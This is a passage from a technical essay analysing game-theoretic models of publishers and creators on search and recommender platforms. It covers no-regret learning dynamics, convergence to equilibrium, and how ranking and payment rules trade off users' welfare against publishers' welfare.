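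The same thing can happen in the publishers' game. Suppose documents have two dimensions, both initial documents are at (0, 0) and the need is at (1, 1). Let distance be the average of the differences in the two coordinates, which is convex but not strictly convex. With g(t) = 2 − t and λ = 0.2, two publishers are in equilibrium whenever the coordinates of each one's document add up to 0.5. A publisher can alternate between (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) forever without regret. The changes don't affect anyone's payoff or the relevance of what users see, but the platform cannot predict which of the two documents the publisher will post.

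With squared distance, the publishers cannot keep this up. The inequality in the proof that uses the concavity of the sum then has some slack, because documents that vary incur larger penalties than their average would. The slack can't exceed ε, so for a common λ

(λ/T) · Σ_t Σ_i d(x_i(t), x̂_i) ≤ ε

If regret is low, most documents must be close to their publisher's average. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.015, the average squared distances from the publishers' own averages add up to at most 0.03. If that total is split evenly among three publishers in one dimension, each publisher's documents are typically about 0.1 from their average. A lasting cycle of any fixed size would eventually violate this limit as regret falls. This result is stronger than the one Madmon and colleagues state, and it helps explain why the documents themselves also converged in their simulations with concave activation functions.

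Even then, a publisher could keep making rare changes. She could put up an absurd page in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is only 20 times in the first million rounds. This would hardly affect her average regret, but she would never stop doing it.

Guaranteeing that the final documents converge requires assumptions about how publishers learn. Most results of this kind cover only two-player zero-sum games, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) note in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*. Some results also apply to monotone games, which satisfy

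Σ_i (∇_i u_i(x) − ∇_i u_i(y)) · (x_i − y_i) ≤ 0

for any two sets of documents x and y, where ∇_i u_i is the slope of publisher i's payoff in her own document. Gemp and Mahadevan (2017), in *Online Monotone Games*, explain the condition roughly as follows: if all players follow their slopes in very small steps, they do not drift away from equilibrium. Monotone games need not be socially concave. But a socially concave game with equal weights is always monotone if its payoffs have second derivatives, so publishers' games with concave activation functions are monotone too.

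For monotone games, Hsieh and colleagues designed algorithms that bring the documents themselves to an equilibrium if every player uses one of them. In one of these algorithms, a publisher weights all the slopes she has observed equally, then takes an additional step assuming the next slope will resemble the last one. She sets her step size from her own feedback, so she doesn't need to know anything about her rivals. The slopes must not change too abruptly, which excludes the root activation function if documents can be at distance 1 from the need.

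Players can fail to reach an equilibrium if their step size is too large. In an example from Hsieh and colleagues, two players each choose a number, one trying to minimise the product of the two numbers and the other trying to maximise it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). With a fixed step size of 0.7, which is slightly too large, the play doesn't converge to the equilibrium, and its average converges to an unrelated point. This is consistent with the theorem because the players' regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. However, an observer who sees stable averages cannot conclude that the players have reached an equilibrium.

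### Publishers who stop learning

Publishers don't have to keep learning forever. Suppose publisher i hires a search engine optimisation expert for T_i rounds and afterwards permanently publishes the average of her documents from those rounds. Madmon and colleagues prove that in a socially concave publishers' game these final documents are an ε-equilibrium with

ε = (1/T_max) · Σ_j [Reg_j(T_j) + (1 + λ_j) · (T_max − T_j)]

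where T_max is the last round in which anyone is still learning.

The proof extends every publisher's record to T_max rounds by adding her average document in each round after she stops, which leaves the average unchanged. The final documents are therefore also the average documents over all T_max rounds, and the earlier theorem applies to them. The proof then only has to bound the regret a publisher accumulates after she stops, which is at most 1 + λ_j per round because payoffs lie between −λ_j and 1.

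Suppose there are three publishers, each with λ = 0.5 and a regret of 5 when she stops.

| When they stop | Calculation | ε |
|---|---|---|
| All at round 1,000 | 15/1,000 | 0.015 |
| One at round 990, two at round 1,000 | (15 + 1.5 × 10)/1,000 | 0.030 |
| One at round 900, two at round 1,000 | (15 + 1.5 × 100)/1,000 | 0.165 |

A publisher who stops 10% early adds 0.15 to the bound, whether the others learn for a thousand rounds or a million. The guarantee is therefore useful only if publishers stop at nearly the same time relative to how long they have been learning. At one edit a day, 1,000 rounds take almost three years, and a difference of one month in the length of two publishers' contracts adds about 0.045.

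The bound is probably far too pessimistic, though. It assumes that in every round after she stops, the publisher earns the lowest possible payoff when another document would have earned the highest. If she stops close to an equilibrium and her rivals stay close to it too, she loses very little per round.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Distance has to be convex, but search systems often compare embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, as the organisers of one of the student competitions did. One minus the cosine is not a convex distance. Suppose the need is at (1, 0) and a publisher moves her document from (0.2, 0) through (0.2, 0.5) to (0.2, 1). Its distance from the need goes from 0 to 0.629 to 0.804. If the distance were convex, the middle value would be at most the average of the other two, 0.402.

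Scaling all embeddings to length 1 solves this problem, because one minus the cosine is then half the squared straight-line distance, which is convex. But the theorem also needs the set of allowed documents to be convex, and after scaling it isn't. The average of two different embeddings of length 1 is shorter than 1, so it is not an allowed document.

A platform can choose to rank by squared distance, but it can't control what publishers lose by changing their pages, and that penalty has to be convex too. It may well be convex if each further departure from the original message hurts more than the last, but not if publishers lose the same amount for any rewrite, however small.

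The theorem covers any publisher with low regret, including one who has only bandit feedback and doesn't know the slope of her payoff. But learning from bandit feedback can be slow even with four documents, and an embedding can have hundreds of coordinates. A publisher could estimate the slope by making a small change to one coordinate at a time, but her rivals would be editing their pages in the meantime.

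The most questionable assumption may be that the average of several documents is a document someone could write. For example, two publishers might write documents on a line, with the need at 1 and the plain difference as the distance. With a linear activation function and b just above 1, a document at x has a score of almost exactly x. Publisher A has λ = 0.22 and can write only her initial document, at 0.5, or one at 1. Publisher B has λ = 0.85 and can write only her initial document, at 0.1, or one at 0.3.

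| Documents (A, B) | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.833 | 0.167 | B, by moving to 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.625 | 0.205 | A, by moving to 1 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.659 | 0.061 | B, by returning to 0.1 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.799 | 0.091 | A, by returning to 0.5 |

This game has no equilibrium in which each publisher sticks to one document, even though the activation function is concave. If both publishers have no regret, in the long run A publishes the document at 1 in about 56% of rounds, and B publishes the document at 0.3 in about half of rounds. If they could write any document in between, the game would have such an equilibrium at about (0.742, 0.192).

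How much this matters depends on how densely possible texts fill the embedding space. If there is always a text close to the average, publishing it instead changes publishers' payoffs little, and ε rises only slightly. A shop can probably find a text close to the average of two versions of the same product page. There may be no text close to the average of a product page and a repair guide, and joining the two into one page need not produce an embedding halfway between them.

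## What simulated learning does to users and publishers

With a concave activation function, the average documents of no-regret publishers approach an equilibrium. Madmon and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether this equilibrium is good for users, how it affects publishers' welfare and how long it takes to reach, none of which the convergence guarantee covers.

By default, each simulated game has three publishers, three information needs with equal shares of demand, three dimensions and λ = 0.5 for every publisher. The program draws the needs and the initial documents uniformly at random from [0,1]^3. Distance is the squared straight-line distance divided by the number of dimensions, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The activation functions are linear (1.00001 − t), root (√(1 − t)) and logarithmic (ln(2.00001 − t)).

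A run ends when the current documents form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.0001, meaning no publisher could gain more than the equivalent of 0.01 percentage points of the audience by changing her document. The program then records user welfare, publisher welfare and the number of rounds. Madmon and colleagues simulated 500 random games at each setting.

### How the simulated publishers learn

The publishers use LRL-OFTRL, short for "log-regularized lifted optimistic follow the regularized leader". It comes from Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games*. In each round, a publisher does the following:

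1. She observes the slope of her payoff at the document she has just published. She gives the slope one extra entry, chosen so that this document scores exactly 0, and adds it to the slopes from earlier rounds.
2. She counts the latest slope a second time, as a guess at what the next one will be. This is the "optimistic" part.
3. She picks a number s between 0 and 1 and a scaled-down document y = s · x that together maximise η · U · (s, y) + ln s + Σ ln y_r, where U is the total from step 2, η is the learning rate and y_r is the r-th coordinate of y.
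4. She publishes x = y/s.

The logarithms penalise large proportional changes, so documents move gradually. The extra number s is there for the proof. Regret can be negative in the original game but not in the enlarged one, which lets Farina and colleagues turn a bound on the players' combined regret into a bound on each player's regret.

Before the first round there are no slopes, and the logarithms alone determine where a publisher starts. They are largest at the corner where every coordinate is 1, so a publisher who follows the algorithm exactly starts there, whatever her initial document is. If the simulations also start this way, the number of rounds to convergence partly reflects the time it takes to move away from that corner, which makes it a weaker measure of how long a shop would need to improve its existing page.

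If all players in a concave game use LRL-OFTRL with a small enough learning rate η, each player's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. In the default game, the proof needs η to be at most about 1/1,150, but the simulations use 1/2. Even at the permitted rate, the bound would be at least 9,216 · ln T, which exceeds the largest regret a publisher could have (1.5 a round) until about round 68,000. The speed of learning in these runs is therefore an empirical finding. The welfare results don't depend on the bound, because the program checks directly whether the documents are an ε-equilibrium.

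### What changes the outcome

Madmon and colleagues compared regret in further simulations of 100 rounds each, after which regret hardly changed. They divided each publisher's regret by 100 and averaged the results over the publishers.

| What increases | Users' welfare | Publishers' welfare | Rounds to converge | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | falls | falls, then rises | no clear effect | rises |
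| Number of publishers | falls | falls, then rises | rise | rises |
| Number of needs | falls, then levels off | rises, then levels off | fall | falls |
| Number of dimensions | hardly changes | hardly changes | rise steeply | rises steeply |
| Flatness of the ranking | falls | rises | rise | rises |

A ranking is flatter when it divides exposure more equally among publishers. The root function is flatter than the linear one because taking the square root of a number between 0 and 1 raises low scores by a larger factor than high ones. Every change that flattens the ranking, including lowering a or raising b or c, benefits publishers, hurts users and slows convergence.

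The trade-off is expected, because publishers have little reason to change their initial documents when relevance has little effect on exposure. Changing them is the only thing that reduces publishers' welfare in this model. The size of the effect is less obvious, but we can calculate it by hand for a symmetric game.

### The trade-off in a game small enough to solve

Suppose that all n publishers have the same initial document and the same λ, and that there is one need at squared distance C from that document. Each publisher only has to choose how far to move along the line towards the need. If she goes a fraction α of the way, her document is at distance (1 − α)²C from the need and α²C from where she started. Her payoff is

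u_i = g((1 − α_i)²C) / Σ_j g((1 − α_j)²C) − λα_i²C

At her best choice, one more small step gains her exactly as much exposure as it costs her in penalty. When everybody has gone the same fraction α, the gain per unit of α is

((n − 1)/n²) · (−g'/g) · 2(1 − α)C

and the cost is 2λαC. The factor 2C appears in both and cancels, which leaves the equilibrium condition

((n − 1)/n²) · (g'/g) · (1 − α) + λα = 0

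where g and its slope g' are taken at the distance (1 − α)²C. Madmon and colleagues drop a C when they differentiate the exposure term, so the condition they print has λCα in place of λα. Their conclusions about which way things move survive this. Numbers calculated from the printed version do not, unless C happens to be 1. With two publishers, λ = 0.5, C = 0.25 and the activation function 1 − t, it would put α at 0.67, and the correct value is 0.36.

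What matters about the activation function is the ratio −g'/g, the proportional rate at which the score falls with distance. (Multiplying g by a constant changes nobody's share, so the slope alone could not be what matters.) Madmon and colleagues show that the left-hand side of the condition increases with α. There is therefore one solution, and a function with a higher −g'/g at every distance leads to a higher α. In equilibrium,

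users' welfare = 1 − (1 − α)²C

publishers' welfare = 1 − nλα²C

A higher α raises the first and lowers the second. In this game, a platform that changes only the activation function cannot improve one without harming the other.

The table gives the solutions for two publishers with λ = 0.5 and C = 1, so the initial documents are as far from the need as possible. If nobody edited, users' welfare would be 0 and publishers' welfare would be 1. The functions 1 − t and ln(2 − t) are limiting cases, because an activation function must be positive at distance 1.

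| Activation function | α | Users' welfare | Publishers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| ln(2 − t) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| √(1 − t) | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 2 − t | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

If g(t) = 1 − t, for example, then −g'/g = 1/(1 − t). With t = (1 − α)², the condition becomes 1 − α = 2α²(2 − α), and its solution between 0 and 1 is α ≈ 0.427.

In this game, no concave activation function gives users higher welfare than g(t) = 1 − t does. A concave function that is still positive at distance 1 must have −g'/g below 1/(1 − t) at every distance, and 1 − t has that ratio. User welfare therefore can't exceed 0.67 under any proportional rule with the convergence guarantee. Softmax with β = 10 would raise user welfare to 0.97 in the same game but lower publisher welfare to 0.31.

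Linear relative-relevance ranking is not a proportional rule, so the ceiling does not apply to it. With the steepest slope allowed, it gives users and publishers 0.75 each in this game. But the slope has to shrink as publishers are added, and with ten publishers the ranking gives users only 0.31, compared with 0.47 for the proportional rule with 1 − t.

### Why publishers' welfare falls and then rises

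The same condition reproduces the odd pattern in publishers' welfare seen in the simulations. The next table uses the activation function 2 − t and changes one parameter at a time.

| Publishers | λ | α | Users' welfare | Publishers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.927 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.934 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.948 |
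| 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.908 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.919 |

Publishers lose most when λ is about 0.21. Below that, they move a long way but the penalty for moving is light, and above it the penalty is heavy enough that they hardly move. Adding publishers also has two opposing effects. Each publisher moves less, because her own edit has less effect on her share, but more publishers incur a penalty.

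Publishers' welfare does not always rise again. With 1 − t in place of 2 − t, it keeps falling in this game, towards 0.75 as λ grows and towards 0.5 as the number of publishers grows. An unedited page has a score of almost zero in this case, so the first small edit always brings a large proportional gain, and publishers never stop competing. The case is extreme because it requires the initial documents to be at the greatest possible distance.

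The symmetric game has only one need, so it cannot explain what happens as needs are added. Madmon and colleagues suggest that a publisher who cannot satisfy many of the needs loses the motivation to be relevant and stays near her initial document. Geometry probably explains part of the effect. With squared distance, a document's average distance from several needs is its distance from their midpoint plus the spread of the needs around that midpoint. A document can match one random need perfectly, but the best compromise between three is 0.056 away from them on average, and with a very large number it is 0.083 away. Meanwhile, the average distance between the midpoint and a typical initial document falls from 0.167 with one need to 0.111 with three and 0.083 with very many. Users would therefore lose and publishers would gain even if nobody's motivation changed, and both effects would level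 off, as they do in the simulations.

### How much of the slowness comes from the algorithm

Madmon and colleagues explain the speed of convergence by the size of the slopes. Flatter rankings have smaller slopes, so documents move less in each round. (In an appendix they write that the *less* uniform rankings converge more slowly, and call this the same pattern as before. Their main results and their regret figures both point the other way, so this looks like a slip.)

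This explanation depends on every publisher having the same learning rate of 1/2 in every game. A publisher facing a flat ranking could take larger steps. The steep slowdown as the number of dimensions grows, which Madmon and colleagues compare to the way ordinary optimisation slows down in larger problems, also depends on the fixed rate. Their distance measure is divided by the number of dimensions, so the slope along each coordinate is about a tenth as large in 30 dimensions as in three. With a fixed learning rate, that alone makes each coordinate move more slowly. The effect of a flat ranking on welfare is a property of the equilibrium, so any method that reaches the equilibrium will produce it. The effect on speed may partly disappear with a different method, or with better tuning of the same one.

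### Why a platform might care about publishers

If only users' welfare mattered, the platform would choose the steepest concave function. In the publishers' game, the only reason to choose a different one is concern for the publishers themselves. The number of publishers is fixed and each always supplies exactly one document, so none can leave or publish less.

A different model supplies a reason. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, assume that creators stick to their own subject and choose only how much to produce. The platform shows user j a given item by creator i with a probability proportional to exp(β_j · w_ij), where w_ij measures how much the user likes that creator's content. A low β_j spreads her attention widely. Creator i's payoff from producing an amount x_i is

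u_i = Σ_j [x_i · exp(β_j · w_ij) / Σ_k x_k · exp(β_j · w_kj)] − c_i(x_i)

where c_i is the cost of production. The game always has exactly one equilibrium if the costs are convex. More precise matching makes users happier with what they see today but reduces how much creators produce, so a platform that keeps raising β ends up with less to recommend.

Some evidence from real platforms links exposure to production. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which creators on a video platform produced considerably more after their exposure was increased, with no loss of quality. They also cite a field experiment on another platform, in which recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce the number of new videos. Although these findings concern how much people produce rather than what they write, which is the subject of the publishers' game, they suggest that a flat ranking can benefit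 users later in a way that the simulations cannot capture. Dekel and colleagues also find that the interests of publishers and users conflict in their model of generated answers, where softmax and linear rules favour publishers and winner-takes-all favours users.

### Softmax and the wrong place to stop

Madmon and colleagues left softmax out of their welfare comparisons because, in the softmax runs mentioned earlier, regret often kept growing even though documents settled. Softmax would otherwise be the obvious alternative to concave functions, which put a ceiling on users' welfare. In one of the softmax runs, with three publishers and β = 10, each publisher's regret grew at a constant rate. In the same game with the linear activation function, it grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

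Publishers can stop moving and still accumulate regret because the algorithm uses only the slopes of their payoffs. It keeps low a sum of terms of the form slope · (y − x), each of which estimates how much a publisher would gain by replacing her document x with y if her payoff were a straight line. When the payoff is concave, the true gain is never larger than this estimate, so a publisher with a slope of zero has no regret. When the payoff is not concave, the slope can be zero at a local maximum even though a more distant document would earn her more.

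A symmetric game with four publishers, β = 10, λ = 0.5 and C = 1 shows this. For softmax, −g'/g is simply β, so the condition for a zero slope gives

α = (3/16) · 10 / ((3/16) · 10 + 0.5) = 0.79

If all four publishers move 79% of the way from their initial documents to the need, each gets a quarter of the exposure and a penalty of 0.312, for a payoff of −0.062. A small move in either direction would lower a publisher's payoff, but going all the way back to her initial document would remove both her exposure and her penalty, and raise her payoff to almost exactly 0. Publishers who start nearby and follow the slopes of their payoffs will settle at 0.79, and the regret of each will grow by 0.062 every round. The publishers in the earlier better-response simulations would not have been stuck there, since they could move as far as 1 in a single step.

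That may not be what went wrong in the random games, where the initial documents were usually much closer to the needs and a retreat would save less. With several needs, a publisher might instead get stuck near one of them when another would give it a higher payoff. Madmon and colleagues do not trace where the documents ended up.

Slope-following methods in general can get stuck in this way. *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (2017) proposes a weaker standard, local regret, for which efficient gradient methods do have guarantees, but these lead only to a local form of equilibrium. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* similarly proves that online gradient descent approximates equilibria in which players have no regret about *small* changes to their choices. Local results are also common in simulations of creators. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025)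 measures welfare after a process of local improvements and notes that such processes typically reach only a local Nash equilibrium. Such welfare figures describe where a particular algorithm stops, and a real publisher willing to rewrite her page from scratch might not stay there.

Is there any method with low external regret in such games? Madmon and colleagues know of none, but this needs qualifying. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee it when payoffs may be non-concave, which rules out LRL-OFTRL and everything like it. They also prove that a randomised method can. In the terms of the publishers' game, it works like this:

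1. The publisher adds up her payoff functions from all past rounds, which tells her what every possible document would have earned in total.
2. She adds a random linear bonus, which tilts the result slightly and makes her choice harder to predict.
3. She publishes the document with the highest total.

Her average regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But she has to know her whole payoff function after each round, and step 3 requires her to find the highest of possibly many peaks. Finding that peak is computationally hard in general, so Suggala and Netrapalli assume that she has a tool for it.

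Achieving low regret need not be hard in three dimensions, because a simulated publisher could calculate the payoff of every document on a fine grid and learn from those payoffs. Such an experiment would show what publishers with low regret do under softmax.

### What random points can show about the web

Madmon and colleagues resample their 500 results to compute intervals around their averages. These intervals indicate how precisely the averages for random games were estimated, but not whether random games resemble the web.

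Because the simulations draw everything uniformly, publishers begin quite close to what users want. The average distance between two random points is 1/6 by the paper's measure, so users' welfare would be about 0.83 if nobody edited anything and all publishers had equal exposure. This leaves little for the ranking to improve. In the symmetric game with three publishers, λ = 0.5 and C = 1/6, users' welfare is 0.92 with the activation function 1 − t and 0.89 with its square root, a gap of 0.03. With C = 1, the gap is 0.14. The direction of the trade-off is the same in both cases, but the difference in size would change someone's judgment of whether it matters.

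Madmon and colleagues also tried other distributions. They drew points from a bell curve centred on the middle of the space, with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each coordinate, and made the initial documents correlated with each other, and likewise the needs. Across nine combinations, the ranking functions kept the same order, and λ had the same effects on both kinds of welfare. The only new pattern was that a higher λ generally meant slower convergence. This is evidence that the trade-off does not depend on uniform draws. But the initial documents were still independent of the needs and shared the same centre, which brings documents and needs even closer together, to an average distance of about 0.08. The ranking matters most in a market where most publishers would rather write about something other than what users are searching for, and none of the nine combinations represents such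 a market.

Real embeddings are also distributed differently from the simulated ones. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites measurements in which vectors from the language models BERT and GPT-2 lay in a narrow cone, so even random sentences looked alike. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that in recent models, how evenly embeddings spread out depends on the task. If all texts are close together, their scores under 1 − t are nearly equal, and the steepest rule in the simulations becomes almost flat. A platform would have to stretch the distances first, and how far it stretched them could matter as much as its choice of activation function.

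Drawing points uniformly in more dimensions does not make them more realistic. In 300 dimensions, nearly all random pairs of points are between 0.13 and 0.20 apart, so every publisher starts out about equally far from every need. On the web, a scrapyard's page is much closer to "used car parts" than a page about Barbados is. The finding that dimension hardly affects welfare therefore applies to points that lack such differences in distance.

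The last simplification is that Madmon and colleagues give every need in a game the same share of users. They remark that enough needs can approximate any distribution of demand, which is true if the needs are chosen to fit that distribution. But needs drawn uniformly at random approximate only uniform demand, however many there are, and in a real market a few popular queries may attract most users. The simulations could be repeated with embeddings of real pages and queries, with each query weighted by how often people search for it. The texts from the student contests would be a natural start, since they also record what the students did next.

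## How much users can lose when learning creators never settle

The concave ranking functions that lead publishers to settle also limit users' welfare. A platform could instead let publishers keep changing their content, provided that users don't lose too much on average. In 2023, Yao and colleagues bounded this average loss for recommender platforms that pay their creators. The bound holds whether or not the creators reach an equilibrium, which matters because one may not exist. A small change can push an item out of a user's recommendations and abruptly change its creator's payoff, and when creators choose from a continuous range of items, there may be no equilibrium even if they can randomize their choices.

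### Top-K recommendation

The platform has m users and n creators. Each round has four steps:

1. Every creator publishes one item from the set she is able to make. All items cost her the same.
2. The platform knows how relevant each item is to each user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shows each user the K most relevant items.
3. The user adds a random amount to the relevance of each item she sees, which stands for things like her mood, and picks the item with the highest total.
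4. That total is the user's utility, and the item's creator earns the same amount.

The random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.28β. If σ_i is the relevance of item i, the user picks it with probability

exp(σ_i/β) / Σ_k exp(σ_k/β)

and her expected utility is

π = β · ln Σ_k exp(σ_k/β)

where the sums run over the K items shown. The first formula is softmax again, but it now describes the user's choice, and a larger β means more randomness instead of less. (One line of the paper's main text has βσ_i in the exponent, which would make noisier users choose more accurately.)

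Suppose a user sees two items with relevance 1 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, she picks the more relevant one 88% of the time and gets an average utility of 1.01. With β = 0.5, she picks it 60% of the time and gets 1.26. Her utility can exceed 1 because she picks whichever item suits her best that day.

With Gumbel noise, the user's expected utility is π whichever item she picks. She picks a less relevant item only when its random part is large, which on average exactly offsets its lower relevance. A creator's expected earnings from each user are therefore π times the probability that the user picks the creator's item. Creators' total earnings equal the sum of π over all users, which is users' welfare, W. The guarantee depends on this equality between creators' earnings and users' welfare.

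Yao and colleagues call this paying for engagement. Each creator sees only her own earnings (bandit feedback) and uses a no-regret method to choose her next item.

### Why regret limits the loss

Yao and colleagues calculate the price of anarchy by dividing the best achievable welfare by that of the worst coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium that no-regret play approaches. The price of total anarchy doesn't require an equilibrium, because it divides the best achievable welfare by the average welfare over the rounds the creators actually played.

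The bound on both ratios comes from a property called smoothness, which Tim Roughgarden introduced. Let s be the items that creators currently publish and s* the items that would maximise users' welfare. A game is smooth if there are positive constants A and B such that, for every s,

Σ_i u_i(s_i*, s_−i) ≥ A · W(s*) − B · W(s)

The left-hand side adds up what each creator would earn if she alone switched to her item in s*. If welfare is far below its maximum, the right-hand side is large, so some creators would earn a lot by switching. Creators with low regret cannot keep passing up such gains, so the price of anarchy is at most (1 + B)/A. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) explains that Roughgarden called such bounds "robust" partly because they cover every coarse correlated equilibrium as well as the Nash equilibria.

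For the creators' game, the argument has four steps:

1. An additional item adds less to welfare when the platform already has more items. Adding the items in s* one by one to everything in s raises welfare from W(s) to at least W(s*), and each would add at least as much if it joined only the rivals' items. So Σ_i [W(s_i*, s_−i) − W(s_−i)] ≥ W(s*) − W(s).
2. A creator always earns at least c times what her item adds to welfare, for a constant c that is never below 1. She earns more than she adds because some of her users would have been fairly happy with another item.
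3. Together, these give Σ_i u_i(s_i*, s_−i) ≥ c · [W(s*) − W(s)], so the game is smooth with A = B = c. (The outline in the paper's main text gives both constants as 1/c, but the full proof has c.)
4. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no creator would gain by committing to s_i*, so the creators' total earnings are at least the left-hand side. Their total earnings are also W. So W ≥ c · [W(s*) − W] on average, which rearranges to W(s*)/W ≤ 1 + 1/c.

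The constant c comes from the case where step 2 leaves the least room, which is when a perfect item replaces an irrelevant one in a list of otherwise irrelevant items. With β = 0.1 and K = 5, the user's utility rises from 0.161 to 1.000. The new item adds 0.839, and since the user almost always picks it, its creator earns 1.000. The ratio is 1.19, so the bound is 1 + 1/1.19 = 1.84. In general, with v = exp(1/β),

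c(β, K) = v · ln(v + K − 1) / ((v + K − 1) · [ln(v + K − 1) − ln K])

When K = 1, c is 1 and the bound is 2.00 for any β. When β = 0.5 and K = 5, the bound is 1.52. It falls as K or β rises, but slowly when users choose carefully. At β = 0.1, a platform would have to show each user more than 150 items to bring the bound down to 1.5.

### Where the loss comes from

A bound of 2 means that users could lose up to half of the achievable welfare, and with K = 1 the loss can come close to that. Suppose ten users want videos about football, and nine others each want a different subject. There are ten creators, and each can cover any one subject. If all ten make football videos, each earns 1, since ten users divide their attention among ten creators. A creator who switches to another subject also earns 1, from its single user, so no creator gains by switching. Ten users get what they want when all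 19 could, a ratio of 1.9. With more creators and subjects in the same pattern, the ratio approaches 2.

In this example, the small subjects are too small to draw a creator away from football. Crowding does less harm when there are many creators for each subject. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024) studies users who each want only one type of content, and finds an equilibrium in which the number of producers of each type is roughly proportional to the size of its audience.

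Yao and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the bound is tight up to constants. With β = 0.1 and K = 5, they prove that some games have a ratio above 1.55, while the bound is 1.84.

They also argue that no other rule for choosing K recommendations could do much better than showing the K most relevant ones. The bound of 1.84 implies that another rule could improve the worst case by at most 46% of the best achievable welfare. Their separate formula for this gap is looser and, with these values, allows an improvement of 99.8%. Neither figure is strong evidence that platforms should stop looking for better rules.

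### Creators who are still learning

In any finite number of rounds, creators still have some regret. If R(T) is the largest regret of any creator after T rounds, the bound on the price of total anarchy is

1 + (1 + (n / (β ln K)) · R(T)/T) / c(β, K)

As average regret goes to zero, this bound approaches 1 + 1/c. The regret term can be divided by m, because the proof uses only the fact that users' total welfare is at least β ln K, while each of the m users gets at least that much. With five creators, β = 0.1 and K = 5, the tighter bound is 2.10 if each creator's average regret is 0.01 per user, and 1.87 if it is 0.001.

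With K = 1, the formula divides by zero. Stopping the proof one step earlier avoids the problem and shows that average welfare is at least half of the maximum, minus half of the creators' combined average regret.

The guarantee requires low regret, as does the convergence theorem for concave activation functions, so it does not automatically cover fictitious play, in which players make the best reply to their rivals' past behaviour. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) notes that fictitious play is known to have vanishing regret only in special cases.

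Creators may be able to learn faster than the bounds for Exp3 suggest. In *Learning in Games*, Foster, Li and colleagues (2016) study smooth games in which each player's payoff is compared with slightly less than that of the best fixed choice, for instance 99% of it. Average welfare then approaches a level just below the usual guarantee, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. They also prove this for bandit feedback, using a new algorithm, and extend the full-feedback result to games where newcomers keep replacing some of the players. Platforms whose creators come and go resemble these games more than games with a fixed group of players.

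### Paying for exposure instead

The guarantee disappears if creators earn the same amount for every user who picks their item, however satisfied that user is. In an example from Yao and colleagues, K = 1 and there are two audiences of equal size. The first wants something specific, and the second is never very happy with anything. One creator can make either a specialist item, with relevance 1 for the first audience and 0 for the second, or a general item, with relevance δ for both. All the other creators can make only irrelevant items.

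With five creators and δ = 0.05, and counting each audience as one user, her choice looks like this:

| Her item | Exposure | Engagement | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| General | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The specialist item gets 0.2 of its exposure from the second audience, where it ties with four equally irrelevant items. If the creator earns by exposure, she makes the general item, and users get a tenth of what they could have had. In general, the ratio of what users could have had to what they get is 1/(2δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. If she earns by engagement, she makes the specialist item.

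The loss is unbounded only when K = 1 or users' choices have almost no randomness. Otherwise, each user gets a utility of at least β ln K, even from irrelevant items, and at most 1 + β ln K, from perfectly relevant ones. The ratio of the best possible welfare to actual welfare therefore cannot exceed 1 + 1/(β ln K) under any payment rule. With β = 0.1 and K = 5, this limit is 7.2.

Yao and colleagues also simulated creators who could either serve one group well or make a "safe" item that everyone found mediocre. With β = 0.1 and K = 2, rewarding creators for exposure consistently gave a worse ratio than rewarding them for engagement, and the ratio could exceed 2 with more than ten creators. The difference was largest when the safe item was worst, and it shrank as K or β increased.

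Real platforms use both kinds of reward, and exposure is more common for new creators. The model leaves out some reasons for this. In the model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform does best to reward a creator with exposure alone up to a certain level, and with money beyond it. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) considers newcomers who decide how much to invest in quality before the platform knows anything about them. It proposes a suitable rule for giving them exposure and a "discovery bounty" that depends on results.

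### What this means for the publishers' game

In the publishers' game, publishers also earn exposure, which adds up to 1 even when every document is irrelevant, so users can lose almost everything. The earlier symmetric game has two publishers, the activation function 2 − t, and initial documents as far as possible from the need. Users' welfare at equilibrium in that game is 0.30 when λ = 1 and 0.05 when λ = 10, but it would be 1 if both publishers matched the need. The ratio of welfare with matching documents to welfare at equilibrium rises from about 3 to about 22, and it keeps growing with λ.

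Smoothness cannot rule this out, because the publishers' payoffs add up to 1 minus their penalties, not to users' welfare. Madmon and colleagues show that publishers settle on average when the activation function is concave, but users may still be badly served. The result of Yao and colleagues complements this one, since it guarantees users more than half of the achievable welfare in the long run when creators are paid for engagement, even though the creators may never settle.

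A search engine does not pay the sites it lists, but a site's income may depend on engagement, as when a shop earns only from visitors who find what they need. If publishers in the game above earned exposure times relevance, minus the same penalty, users' welfare at λ = 1 would rise from 0.30 to 0.61. Publishers would then have more reason to improve their documents, because a better document would attract more visitors and earn more from each one.

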